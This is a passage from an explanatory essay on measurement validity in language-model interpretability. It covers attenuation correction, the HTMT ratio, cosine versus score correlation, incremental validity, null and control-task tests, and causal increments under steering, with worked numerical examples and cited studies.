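$$\text{rel}_n = \frac{n \times \text{rel}_1}{1 + (n-1)\,\text{rel}_1}$$

A score with a reliability of 0.60 on one wording reaches 0.75 when she averages two wordings and 0.86 with four.

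The correction for attenuation assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. This weakness matters more for models than for questionnaires, because if a researcher computes both scores from the same activation, an odd wording can push both in the same direction. Suppose two constructs truly correlate at 0.60, each score has a reliability of 0.75, and the errors correlate at 0.80. The observed correlation is $0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.80 = 0.65$, and the correction raises it to 0.87, so two fairly different constructs look like near-duplicates. The researcher can avoid this by computing each score from a different paraphrase of each question. If the paraphrases have no errors in common, the observed correlation falls to 0.45 and the correction gives the true value of 0.60.

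Correlations corrected for measurement error can also exceed 1, usually because the reliability estimates are too low or the errors are related. But a matrix of uncorrected correlations is hard to interpret when some measures are much noisier than others. Marsh and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, therefore keep Campbell and Fiske's comparisons but apply them to correlations from a statistical model that separates out measurement error.

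### The heterotrait-monotrait ratio and its cut-offs

Many researchers have several questions about each construct but only one method, so they can't build the full matrix. In 2015 a team in marketing research proposed the heterotrait-monotrait ratio (HTMT) for this situation:

$$\text{HTMT} = \frac{\bar r_{12}}{\sqrt{\bar r_{11} \times \bar r_{22}}}$$

Here $\bar r_{12}$ is the average correlation between a question about one construct and a question about the other, while $\bar r_{11}$ and $\bar r_{22}$ are the average correlations among questions about the same construct. In a model, probes trained on different datasets can take the place of questions. Suppose the average correlation is 0.80 among three error-awareness probes, 0.72 among three confidence probes, and 0.66 between the two kinds. The HTMT is then $0.66/\sqrt{0.576}$, or 0.87. The two kinds of probe therefore count as measuring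 the same thing under the usual cut-off of 0.85, but not under the other usual cut-off, 0.90.

Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, proved that the HTMT is the correction for unreliability in another form. In the example, the average of the three error-awareness probes correlates at 0.786 with the average of the three confidence probes, and the two averages have reliabilities of 0.923 and 0.885. Correcting this correlation for unreliability as before gives 0.87 again. The HTMT became popular as a new test for duplicate measures, but psychologists had already been using corrected correlations for that purpose for decades, and the reliability coefficient involved dates from 1910.

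The HTMT also assumes that all the questions are equally good. When Rönkkö and Cho simulated questions of very unequal quality, the HTMT averaged 0.88 for a true correlation of 0.80, and 1.10 for a true correlation of 1. Probes trained on different datasets will usually differ in quality too. *HTMT2* (Roemer, Schuberth and Henseler, 2021) offers a less biased version, but it works only if all the correlations are positive.

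Rönkkö and Cho's larger objection is to fixed cut-offs. They argue that simulations can't identify the right one, because the answer depends largely on how researchers set up the simulation. Psychologists also judge similar correlations differently in practice. They accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at a corrected correlation of 0.83, while critics called grit redundant at 0.84. Rönkkö and Cho suggest grades instead, based on the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the corrected correlation. Below 0.8 there is no evidence of a problem, from 0.8 to 0.9 the problem is marginal, from 0.9 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above it is severe. An estimate of 0.84 with an interval from 0.74 to 0.94 is a moderate problem, but with more data the interval might shrink to 0.82 to 0.86, making the problem marginal. This puts the burden of proof on whoever claims two measures are different,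 which seems right for someone proposing a new name.

They also give examples in which any correlation cut-off would mislead. Biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population, yet they have different causes and consequences. Conversely, two thermometers can both measure temperature yet correlate at only about 0.45, if one works only above freezing, the other works only below it, and each shows zero outside its range. Sparse autoencoders can make one measure look like two in the same way. Their features usually can't be negative, so an autoencoder may need two features for one scale that runs from certain to uncertain. If the scale has a normal distribution and splits at its midpoint, those two features correlate at only $-0.47$.

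### Why the angle between two directions is not enough

With two directions, it is tempting to skip the scores and compare the vectors themselves. Interpretability researchers often report the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles (orthogonal). But the correlation of the scores also depends on how the activations vary:

$$\text{corr} = \frac{w_1^\top C\, w_2}{\sqrt{(w_1^\top C\, w_1)(w_2^\top C\, w_2)}}$$

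$C$ is the covariance matrix of the activations, which records how much each coordinate varies across the prompts and how the coordinates vary together. The cosine equals this correlation for every pair of directions only if all coordinates vary equally and independently, which is not true of real activations.

The directions $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0, 1)$ are orthogonal, and each gives a score equal to one coordinate. If the two coordinates correlate at 0.9 across the prompts, so do the scores. So although the directions for stated confidence and accuracy described earlier are nearly orthogonal, their scores may still be closely related.

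Retraining a probe can produce the same effect. Suppose the first coordinate has a variance of 1 and the second has a variance of 0.01. The weight on the second coordinate hardly affects the scores, so one training run may produce the weights $(1, 1)$ and another $(1, -1)$. These directions are orthogonal, but their scores correlate at $0.99/1.01 = 0.98$.

Similar directions can also give very different scores. Let $w_1 = (1, 0)$ and $w_2 = (0.9, 0.436)$, which have a cosine of 0.9, and let the two coordinates vary independently with variances of 1 and 100, so that $C = \text{diag}(1, 100)$. The covariance of the two scores is 0.9. The first score has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of $0.81 + 100 \times 0.19$, or about 19.8. The correlation is therefore $0.9/\sqrt{19.8}$, or about 0.20. It is low because most of the second score's variance comes from the second coordinate,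 which has no weight in the first score.

$C$ depends on the prompts, so the correlation does too, as in the earlier example of trivia and arithmetic. The same two directions correlate at 0.90 on prompts where both coordinates have a variance of 1, and at 0.999 on prompts where the variances are 100 and 1.

A small cosine is also the default. In 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions typically has a magnitude of about 0.016, so 0.1 is far more than chance would produce but still a small overlap. The angle does matter for steering, because two orthogonal directions push the model differently even if their scores agree on every ordinary prompt.

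### Two readings of the same reasoning step

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. At each reasoning step, they used the logit lens to read the probability of the correct answer. They checked these readings against Patchscopes, a method that copies an activation into a separate prompt and has the model put its content into words. The comparison covered 8,864 steps from three models and seven benchmarks.

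The two methods agreed on 75.6% of steps at middle layers and 74.7% at final layers. In nearly all the disagreements, only Patchscopes detected the correct answer. The lens alone detected it on 0.0% of steps at middle layers and 1.5% at final layers. The team concluded that the lens is conservative because it misses some answers but hardly ever detects one that Patchscopes doesn't.

That is a reasonable reading, but the middle-layer percentages would also fit a lens that detected nothing there. If the lens never detected the answer at middle layers, Patchscopes alone would detect it on 24.4% of steps, the lens alone on none, and both methods would find nothing on the other 75.6%. These match the reported figures, yet the lens would contribute no information. The figures would also be the same if the lens detected the answer on 40% of steps and Patchscopes detected it on those steps plus another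 24.4%, but then the two methods' results would correlate at 0.61. Telling these cases apart requires knowing how often each method detected the answer. This is a serious question at middle layers because, in most of the team's tests on Llama 3.1 8B, over 80% of the rise in the answer's probability came in the last 13% of layers.

Li and colleagues met the same difficulty with another comparison. Three language models sorted 300 cases into five categories and agreed in 77 to 82% of pairwise comparisons. A standard coefficient that allows for agreement by chance was only 0.36, because 82% of all the labels were the same one. (A different coefficient, which the team considered more stable with such lopsided labels, was 0.78.)

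The logit lens agreed even better with the tuned lens, which adds a small trained correction at each layer. In four tests, they gave the same yes-or-no reading at least 99.2% of the time. But the two methods are closely related, so their agreement is closer to evidence of reliability than of validity.

The team also argued that one of their measures was new because it correlated only weakly with a simpler one. The new measure is how often the lens reading matches whether the written reasoning has already stated the answer. The simpler one is the share of cases in which the model had committed by the halfway point. Across 56 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation was only 0.048, and the team concluded that the two measures capture essentially unrelated information. But with 56 data points, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about $-0.2$ to 0.3. Both measures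 also come from the same curve of answer probabilities. They summarize different features of it, which is a good reason to report both, but a low correlation between them doesn't show that the model has two separate internal states.

### A ratio for circuits

A circuit is a set of components, such as attention heads, that together carry out a task. Methods for finding circuits give each head an importance score, and a method that picked out the same influential heads for every task would tell researchers little about any of them. Mechanistic Validity offers a "discriminant ratio" to detect this:

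$$D = 1 - \frac{r_{\text{disc}}}{r_{\text{conv}}}$$

$r_{\text{disc}}$ is the rank correlation between the scores that one method gives the heads on two different tasks, and $r_{\text{conv}}$ is the correlation between two methods' scores on the same task. If these are 0.30 and 0.75, $D$ is $1 - 0.30/0.75 = 0.60$. $D$ expresses Campbell and Fiske's third condition as a single number, since it is positive only when two methods agree on the same task more closely than one method's scores agree across tasks.

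The ratio is so far a proposal. Its description includes a formula, thresholds and a script name, but no author and no values from a real model. The project's *Case Study* examines a well-known circuit in GPT-2 that works out who receives something in a sentence. It lists the circuit's activity on related tasks as untested. The thresholds also vary, with "good" discrimination starting at 0.5 in one place and "strong" discrimination at 0.6 in another.

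The ratio can also be high when the methods are weak. If two methods' scores for the same task correlate at only 0.20, and one method's scores correlate at 0.05 across tasks, $D$ is 0.75, which is better than in the example above. Publishing both correlations is therefore safer. The methods must also be different enough for $r_{\text{conv}}$ to be meaningful. The project accepts pairs such as activation patching and a classifier that reads only the weights, because only the first intervenes on a running model. It rejects pairs of two kinds of ablation, which are likely to share errors.

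Even independent methods can agree on the wrong answer. One check is to test them on models where the answer is known. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) points to InterpBench, a collection of 86 partly artificial transformers with known circuits.

### Choosing prompts on which the measures should part

Suppose two measures each sort 1,000 trivia questions into an upper and a lower half, and they disagree about only 20. They correlate at 0.96, but the correlation doesn't show which questions they disagree about. Those 20 could be the questions on which the model is confidently wrong, where a difference between the measures matters most to an auditor.

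The choice of prompts can also make different constructs impossible to separate. Rönkkö and Cho imagine a study that samples only blond men and dark-haired women. Hair color and gender then correlate perfectly, and no statistical correction can separate them. Truth and pleasantness are just as inseparable in a set of statements where all the true ones are pleasant and all the false ones are unpleasant. Researchers can avoid this by including pleasant falsehoods and unpleasant truths, ideally with equal numbers of all four combinations.

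Prompts that are too alike cause the opposite error. According to Simply Psychology's *Discriminant Validity*, a narrow range of scores lowers correlations and makes measures look more distinct than they are. Suppose two scores measure the same confidence, each with an error variance of 1. On a wide mix of questions, where confidence has a variance of 4, they correlate at $4/5 = 0.80$. On easy questions, where its variance is 0.5, they correlate at $0.5/1.5 = 0.33$. Correcting for unreliability gives a correlation of 1 in both cases, but only if the researcher estimates the reliabilities on the same questions used to calculate the correlation.

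To tell two measures apart, researchers can start by looking for cases where the names imply different readings. Confidence and error awareness, for example, should differ when a question has many right answers. A model asked to name a river in France may split its probability among the Seine, the Loire and the Rhône, so whichever it names will be correct but have a low probability. A measure of confidence should be low here, but a measure of error awareness should not indicate an error. Common misconceptions test the reverse case, where the model is confident in a wrong answer and error awareness, if it exists, should still indicate an error.

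Each test prompt also needs a close partner on which the measures should agree, such as a question about which river flows through Paris. The protocol in *When Circuits Are Too Broad* has similar controls for claims about circuits and features. It tests whether a proposed mechanism still holds under rewrites that leave the task unchanged and fails on matched examples where it shouldn't apply.

Searching a large pool of prompts for those on which the two scores differ most is quicker, but it will always find some, even if the measures differ only by noise. The search is a good source of ideas if the researcher then works out what the prompts have in common, writes new ones of the same kind, and checks whether the gap returns. A gap caused by noise will mostly disappear on the new prompts.

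If the two measures still agree on prompts where they should differ if they capture different things, the case that they are the same is much stronger, though only for the kinds of prompts tested. If nobody can describe a prompt on which error awareness and confidence should differ, nobody can yet test whether "error awareness" is more than a new name for confidence.

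## How much must a new measure add to prediction?

Two measures can correlate highly and still differ on the few questions that matter most, so a researcher with a new measure should also test whether it improves predictions. She fits one statistical model that predicts the outcome from the existing measures, then a second that adds the new measure. These models are nested, meaning that the larger contains everything in the smaller. The improvement in prediction from the first to the second is the new measure's incremental validity.

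With one old measure and one new one, a linear model explains this share of the outcome's variance:

$$R^2 = \frac{r_1^2 + r_2^2 - 2\,r_1 r_2 r_{12}}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

Here $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the correlations of the old and new measures with the outcome, and $r_{12}$ is their correlation with each other. Suppose the outcome is the share of a model's repeated answers to a question that are right. The log-probability of the answer correlates with it at 0.6, and the new direction at 0.5. Log-probability alone explains 36% of the variance. If the two measures are unrelated, together they explain 61%, but if they correlate at 0.8 they explain only 36.1%. Subtracting $r_1^2$ gives the gain directly:

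$$\text{gain} = \frac{(r_2 - r_1 r_{12})^2}{1 - r_{12}^2}$$

The gain is zero when $r_2 = r_1 r_{12}$, which means the new measure correlates with the outcome exactly as strongly as its overlap with the old one implies. The rough check on grit used the same product, $0.84 \times 0.22 = 0.18$.

A measure that is uncorrelated with the outcome can also add a lot. If $r_1 = 0.6$, $r_2 = 0$ and $r_{12} = -0.5$, the gain is 12 points. For example, the total log-probability of an answer falls as the answer gets longer. A direction that tracks length may be uncorrelated with correctness, but combining it with the log-probability can correct for length and improve the prediction of errors. Better prediction therefore doesn't show that the new measure represents errors.

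Adding a new measure never makes a model do worse on the data used to fit it, even if the measure is random. A probe with 4,096 weights can perfectly fit arbitrary labels for a few thousand activations. Researchers therefore compare the models with and without the new measure on held-out questions, and they must keep near-copies of a question on the same side of the split. Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, wrote each physics problem in four versions that differed in one irrelevant detail, and held out all four together.

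For a yes-or-no outcome, researchers usually report the gain in AUROC or the fall in log loss. Log loss is the average of $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to what happened. A forecast of 50% has a log loss of 1 bit, and a forecast of 80% that comes true has a log loss of 0.32 bits. AUROC cannot exceed 1, which can hide a difference between two good models. In the open-ended task of Li and colleagues, language models had to name entries in cybersecurity catalogs, and an error meant naming an entry that doesn't exist. For one model, a classifier that saw only the name reached an AUROC of 0.983, so hidden states could add at most 0.017. On their own, hidden states detected errors better in this task than on multiple-choice questions, but they added less.

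### How a copy improves the prediction

Suppose the error-awareness direction is nothing but the model's confidence under another name. The researcher might expect it to add nothing to the output probability. But both measures are noisy readings of confidence, since a different wording of the question would have given slightly different values. Let confidence itself correlate at 0.70 with the outcome, and let each reading have a reliability of 0.80. Each reading then correlates with the outcome at $0.70 \times \sqrt{0.80} = 0.626$ and explains 39.2% of the variance. The readings correlate with each other at 0.80, so together they explain

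$$R^2 = \frac{0.392 + 0.392 - 2 \times 0.392 \times 0.80}{1 - 0.64} = 0.436.$$

The relabeled measure has added 4.4 points. With 1,000 questions its t-statistic is about 8.8, and researchers usually call anything above 2 significant.

The gain comes from averaging out noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of the two readings a reliability of 0.889, and $0.49 \times 0.889$ is again 0.436. A perfect reading of confidence would explain 49%, so a baseline with a single reading leaves 9.8 percentage points, some of which any copy can recover. The same thing happens with classifiers. If right and wrong answers differ in confidence by 1.5 standard deviations, and each reading has a reliability of 0.80 within each group, one reading gives an AUROC of 0.829 and two give 0.841.

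*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) shows that a new measure can appear to add to prediction only because the old measure is unreliable. It uses simulated data on ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths, which both rise on hot days. Over 120 days, the two correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature removed the correlation, but controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.40, left a correlation of 0.33. In 10,000 repetitions of the simulation, ice cream sales appeared to add to the heat ratings as a predictor of deaths 92% of the time.

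When an existing measure is noisy, a second measure of the same construct can improve prediction, and a larger sample makes that improvement more likely to be statistically significant. Suppose two questionnaires measure one construct, each with a reliability of 0.80, and the construct correlates at 0.5 with the outcome. Westfall and Yarkoni calculate that researchers with a sample of 300 people will wrongly conclude more than 65% of the time that the questionnaires measure separate constructs. This error rate approaches 100% as the sample grows. Interpretability researchers can easily run tens of thousands of prompts, so a tiny p-value for a new direction's added prediction is very weak evidence that the direction is a new quantity.

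The researcher should therefore compare the direction's gain with the gain from a second copy of the old measure, not with zero. She can easily make this copy for a language model by paraphrasing each question and recording the output probability again. In the example, the copy also adds 4.4 points, so the direction's gain doesn't show that it measures anything new. If she puts both copies in the baseline, the direction still adds 1.7 points, but a third copy would add the same amount.

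This comparison fails if the direction is less noisy than the output probability. A relabel with a reliability of 0.95 would add 7.8 points, well above the copy's 4.4, although it measures the same thing. A direction that averages over many tokens could easily be that reliable. She can reduce this problem by averaging the output probability over twenty paraphrases. If their errors are independent, the average has a reliability of 0.99, and no relabel can add more than 0.6 points.

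The alternative is to correct all three correlations for unreliability before using the formula. Suppose the direction measures something distinct, which correlates with confidence at 0.80 and is related to the outcome only through confidence. If both measures have a reliability of 0.80, the observed correlations are 0.626, 0.501 and 0.64, and the direction appears to add 1.7 points. The corrected correlations are 0.70, 0.56 and 0.80, and the gain is zero. For a pure relabel, the corrected $r_{12}$ is 1 and the formula divides by zero, because there is only one construct. The result depends on the reliabilities she assumes. If she uses 0.90 for both measures, the direction still seems to add 0.7 points. Westfall and Yarkoni recommend repeating the analysis over a range of assumed reliabilities when the data can't supply an estimate.

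Westfall and Yarkoni also tried the correction on real data from 604 people who completed two personality questionnaires. Ordinary regression suggested that the two questionnaires' versions of extraversion independently predicted many kinds of behavior, although psychologists consider them the same trait. After modeling the error, they almost never found this. Honesty-humility, which only one questionnaire measures, still predicted some behaviors, so the correction doesn't erase every gain.

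An auditor who only wants to catch errors can use the 4.4-point gain whatever its source, but she can't cite it as evidence of a second construct.

### What to put in the baseline

A good score can have many ordinary explanations, and each baseline tests one of them:

| Baseline | Explanation that the new measure rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| Chance, or always guessing the commonest label | The score is unrelated to the outcome |
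| Shuffled labels | The procedure finds patterns in noise, or leaks test data |
| An untrained network | The result comes from the input and the architecture, not from training |
| The input text alone | Topic, length or wording gives the outcome away |
| Output probabilities | The measure is confidence under another name |
| Activation magnitude | The score mostly reflects the length of the activation vector |
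| The logit lens at the same layer | The measure is an early view of the coming prediction |
| A supervised probe with the same data | Any method with these labels would have done as well |

Output probabilities, activation magnitude and the lens reading all belong in the baseline of the nested comparison, because comparing a new measure with each one separately doesn't show whether it adds anything to all of them together. The result can also depend on what else the baseline contains. On his second set of questions, Kirin found that hidden states added 0.153 to the AUROC from token log-probabilities alone. When the baseline also included six facts about the question, such as its length and the depth of the proof it required, hidden states added only about 0.05.

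A classifier that sees only the text can be a strong baseline. *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought* (2026) compares probes with classifiers that saw only the words of each piece of reasoning. The probes did better overall in all three models, but the text classifiers did slightly better on reasoning that broke a problem into parts, which tended to use stock phrases. Misleading wording can weaken this baseline. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports that on 220 queries written to be misleading in this way, probes on Llama 3.1 8B beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points. A language model that reads the same text would be much harder to beat than a word count.

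*LLM Microscope* (2025) reports that classifiers built on logit lens readings could predict from very early layers whether an answer would be correct. A direction from the middle of the network therefore needs to be compared with the logit lens at that layer as well as with the final probabilities.

It also helps to run the comparison in reverse, adding the old measure to the new one. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) describes adding a sentence's probability to a probe that predicted grammaticality from hidden states. This improved the predictions only a little, and the hidden states also predicted the probability fairly well, so the probe already had access to most of the useful information in the probability. Only the usual comparison, which adds the probe to the probability, can show how much the probe contributes beyond that information.

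A supervised linear probe trained on the whole activation can already give any direction in it whatever weight is useful. With enough data, adding a direction from the same layer therefore can't improve the best linear probe's predictions, however novel the direction is. The probe is a fair test of a new *method* for finding directions, but it can't test whether a direction duplicates an older measure.

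### Tests with nothing to find

Interpretability researchers first made such comparisons routine with nulls, versions of the test in which the claimed structure can't exist. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested methods that highlight the pixels that supposedly matter most to an image classifier's decision. One test replaced the trained weights with random ones, and another retrained the network on shuffled labels. A map that explains what the network has learned should change in both cases. The maps from plain gradients and GradCAM did change, but those from Guided Backpropagation hardly changed even when all the weights were random. People had taken the Guided Backpropagation maps for explanations of the model, but they looked much like the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing method that uses no trained network.

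In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied that the choice of images had influenced this result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its picture, so a correct map may highlight it whether or not the network is trained. They built tasks in which trained and untrained networks should respond to different things, such as pairs of photographs where only one determined the label. Guided Backpropagation also passed on these tasks. They agreed that a useful map must depend on the model, but passing such a test gives little reason to prefer one method over another.

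*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) applied a related idea to probes, to find out whether a probe that identifies parts of speech reads them from the activations or learns them itself. The control task randomly assigned each distinct word one of 45 tags, which the word kept wherever it appeared. A probe can succeed only by recognizing each word and memorizing its tag. The paper defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

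On the first layer of ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or selectivity, of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. It gained 0.1 points of accuracy but was much more able to memorize. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy could also reverse their order. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity was higher, at 31.4.

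A control task differs from ordinary label shuffling, which gives every *occurrence* of a word its own random label. With shuffled labels, nothing carries over to held-out text, so even a probe that memorizes everything falls to chance. In their 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues still present selectivity as a standard check, but they describe control tasks only as assigning random labels to inputs. A researcher who followed that description literally could run the weaker shuffling test.

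*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization, because a word like "love", which can be a noun or a verb, always has the same tag in that task. Control tasks can also give the wrong verdict. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a method that uses prompts instead of a separate classifier. It scored 74.5% on the random tags, which made it look like the least selective method, although a comparison with random models had indicated the opposite. The paper's explanation is that a capable language model can learn arbitrary tags whatever its representations contain. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to transmit both the labels and the probe, so that memorization increases the total.

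These tests show that there is something to find, but not whether it is new, so none of them can detect a jangle (an old measure with a new name). A direction that copied output confidence exactly could still be highly selective, vanish in an untrained network and fail on shuffled labels.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, came closer to a test of novelty. Researchers had usually measured a representation's accuracy and subtracted the baseline's. Suppose a layer encodes parts of speech only for ambiguous words like "love". The word's identity alone is enough for most words, so the layer scores below the baseline and looks worthless, although it contains exactly what the baseline lacks. Hewitt's team instead trained one probe on the baseline and the layer together and another on the baseline alone:

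$$\text{Perf}([B;\,h]) - \text{Perf}([B;\,0])$$

$B$ is the baseline, $h$ is the layer's activation, and the zeros replace $h$ to keep the input the same length. When performance is measured by log loss, the difference estimates how many bits of usable information the layer adds to the baseline. This is the incremental validity that Sechrest asked for in 1963, applied to activations instead of test scores.

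For parts of speech in ELMo, plain subtraction gave 0.20 bits at the first layer and 0.16 at the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. So about half of the decline measured by subtraction was in information that the word's identity already supplied. In RoBERTa, a larger model, part-of-speech information beyond the word's identity lasted into much deeper layers than subtraction indicated. For named entities and sentiment, the two methods showed the same trends.

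*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to predicting which hidden states from a model's written reasoning will recover an answer when researchers insert them elsewhere. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only a state's position. The researchers therefore used two controls. One gave all states at the same position the same random label, and the other shuffled the real labels within each position. All 50 probes beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

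*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the untrained network into a formal test. Its title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists scanned a dead salmon while showing it photographs of people. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond, because it didn't correct for the number of comparisons. For a neural network, the researcher repeats her whole analysis on $B$ randomized copies and counts the $k$ copies that do at least as well as the real one:

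$$\hat p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

Twenty randomized copies of a model are enough for a p-value of 0.048. Probes for sentiment in film reviews beat guessing at every layer of BERT, an older language model, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from 100 randomized copies. In a small model called Pythia-160M, the vectors for place names explained about 45% of the variance in latitude and longitude before any layer had processed them. By the final layers, the trained network clearly beat networks with random layers, so its layers had added to the prediction, though less than a comparison with chance would suggest. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem with common quality scores for sparse autoencoders.

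### Giving the old measure a fair chance

Researchers usually put more effort into their own method than into the methods they compare it with, but Mishra and colleagues took more care than most. They wanted to predict whether an irrelevant detail would noticeably lower a model's probability for the right answer. Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.760, against 0.480 for a language model acting as judge and 0.651 for a classifier on the prompt's words. They also used the same labels to train a classifier on the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, and it reached 0.727. They resampled the same problems for the probe and the entropy classifier, calculated an interval for the difference, and concluded that the two performed about equally well.

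Even this comparison may favor the probe a little, because 0.760 was the best result from the model's 28 layers, while the entropy baseline involved no choice of layer. Suppose every layer has a true AUROC of 0.72 and chance independently shifts each measured value by about 0.02. The highest measured value will then average about 0.76. Results from neighboring layers tend to vary together, so the real bias is probably smaller. Researchers can avoid this bias by choosing the layer using only the training data, or by fixing the layer beforehand, as Li and colleagues did at 70% of each model's depth.

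Li's team also checked that their baseline was strong enough. A model that combines many predictors can do worse than one of them alone, and adding hidden states could then seem to improve prediction when it only repaired the baseline. They required the combined baseline to be no more than 0.02 below its best component, and set that limit before looking at the labels. Kirin met a related problem, because reducing the number of dimensions could discard the baseline features. He therefore compressed only the hidden states and added the baseline features afterward.

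A negative result also needs a check, because a weak procedure will miss a real gain. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) describes testing a probe on random noise and shuffled labels, where it should fail, and on a feature that encodes the outcome, where it should succeed.

The methods being compared must also use similar amounts of labeled data and computation. Asking a model the same question twenty times may predict errors better than a probe does, but it takes about twenty times as much computation. A method that finds a direction without labels will often lose to a probe trained on thousands of them. That result shows that labels help, but it is weak evidence about whether the direction is new. The method should instead be compared with others that need few or no labels, such as taking the direction along which the activations vary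 most, or training a probe on a few dozen labeled examples. If the researcher used labels to choose the best of many directions found without them, she should also give those labels to the probe.

### Better prediction and worse explanation

A new measure that passes all these tests and improves prediction may still be a poor guide to what happens inside the AI model. *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* (Del Giudice, 2024) is named for the mistake of treating a predictive model as an explanation without considering the tradeoffs made to improve its predictions. A variable can predict better than its rivals merely because it contains less measurement error, as the relabel with a reliability of 0.95 did. Methods that prevent overfitting can also give a false impression of the AI model's structure. A penalty that favors few nonzero weights will tend to select a handful of neurons even if the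 information is spread over thousands, so finding "twelve error neurons" this way is little evidence that only twelve neurons carry information about errors.

When predictors overlap, many different models can predict about equally well. Del Giudice discusses a study in which five classifiers identified people's sex from brain scans with 86 to 90% accuracy. Their scores correlated at 0.87 on average, yet they relied on quite different brain regions. The researchers took this as evidence against distinct male and female brain types. Del Giudice replies that this doesn't follow, since classifiers can rely on different regions among those that overlap, even when the underlying differences are stable. Likewise, if two probes predict a model's errors equally well from different neurons, their accuracy gives no reason to favor either set as the place where the model represents errors, but the disagreement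 doesn't show that the model has no such representation.

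## What can interventions show that correlations cannot?

If two probes predict a model's errors equally well from different neurons, a researcher can change each set of neurons and see which change alters the model's answers. As the error-awareness example showed, this test can give a different result from a prediction test. A probe can improve error prediction by reading information that no later layer uses, and changing that information would not affect the answer. Conversely, suppose layer 10 computes a value that later layers pass on intact to the output probability. The value does not improve error prediction once the output probability is known, but changing it changes the answer because the model computes its answer from it.

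*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal to explain what an intervention can and can't show. If changing the activations at some layer changes how often a model refuses requests, then intervening there affects refusal under the tested conditions. This doesn't show that the layer contains *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals).

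### The effect that remains

To show that a new direction does something an old measure doesn't, a researcher needs to test how much the direction still affects the output after she removes the old measure's contribution or holds it fixed. This remaining effect is the direction's causal increment, the causal counterpart of incremental validity.

Steering with the new direction usually applies some of the old one too. Let $o$ and $n$ be the old and new directions, both of length 1, with cosine $c$. Adding $n$ at strength $\alpha$ is the same as adding two pieces:

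$$\alpha n = \alpha c\, o + \alpha\sqrt{1-c^2}\; u$$

Here $u$ is the part of $n$ orthogonal to $o$, rescaled to length 1. If the cosine between $n$ and $o$ is 0.8, a researcher who adds $n$ at strength 10 is adding $o$ at strength 8 and $u$ at strength 6. She should therefore compare her result with the old direction at strength 8, not with no steering. Suppose the model abstains on 10% of questions without steering, on 42% with the old direction at 8, and on 50% with the new direction at 10. The causal increment of the new direction is 8 percentage points, although abstention is 40 points higher than without steering.

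This dose problem remains even when both directions are applied at the same strength. If the old direction at strength 10 produces 51% abstention, the new one looks useless, although its orthogonal part added 8 points. A small cosine between the directions doesn't fully prevent the problem either. If the cosine is 0.3, applying the new direction at strength 20 also applies the old one at strength 6.

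She can also steer with $u$ alone, at strength 6. If the effects added up, this would raise abstention by the same 8 points. Neural networks are not linear, however, so $u$ might do nothing until the old direction has brought the model close to abstaining. Running both versions is useful because a disagreement between them shows that the two directions interact.

Researchers often use random directions of equal length as a control, because any large push can disrupt a model. But a random direction is almost orthogonal to the old direction, so any near-copy of the old direction will have a larger effect. The control can therefore show that the new direction matters but not that it is new. Suppose the new push has length 10 and a component of 8 along the old direction. A better control combines a push of 8 along the old direction with a random orthogonal push of 6, which matches both the total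 length and the component along the old direction.

Clamping means setting the old coordinate to a chosen value $t$:

$$h' = h + (t - o\cdot h)\,o$$

If the researcher moves the activation along $n$ and then clamps the old coordinate to its original value, she is left with only the push along $u$, the orthogonal part of $n$. Clamping at a single layer is therefore the same as steering with $u$. But later layers may change the old coordinate in response to $u$, which she can prevent by clamping it at every later layer too. If the effect then disappears, the new direction was acting through the old one, so it is a cause of the old quantity rather than a duplicate of it.

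Clamping $o$ controls for the old measure only as well as $o$ captures it. Output entropy, for example, isn't a coordinate of any middle layer, so a researcher can't clamp it there directly. The researcher can instead adjust the steering strengths until the old and new directions produce the same entropy, then look for other differences in the model's behavior.

Double dissociation, a standard form of evidence in studies of brain damage, compares how removing each of two components affects two tasks. If removing component A harms task 1 but not task 2, task 1 may simply be more fragile. But if removing component B harms task 2 more than task 1, fragility can't explain both results, and A and B are unlikely to be stronger and weaker versions of one thing.

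### Induction heads and function-vector heads

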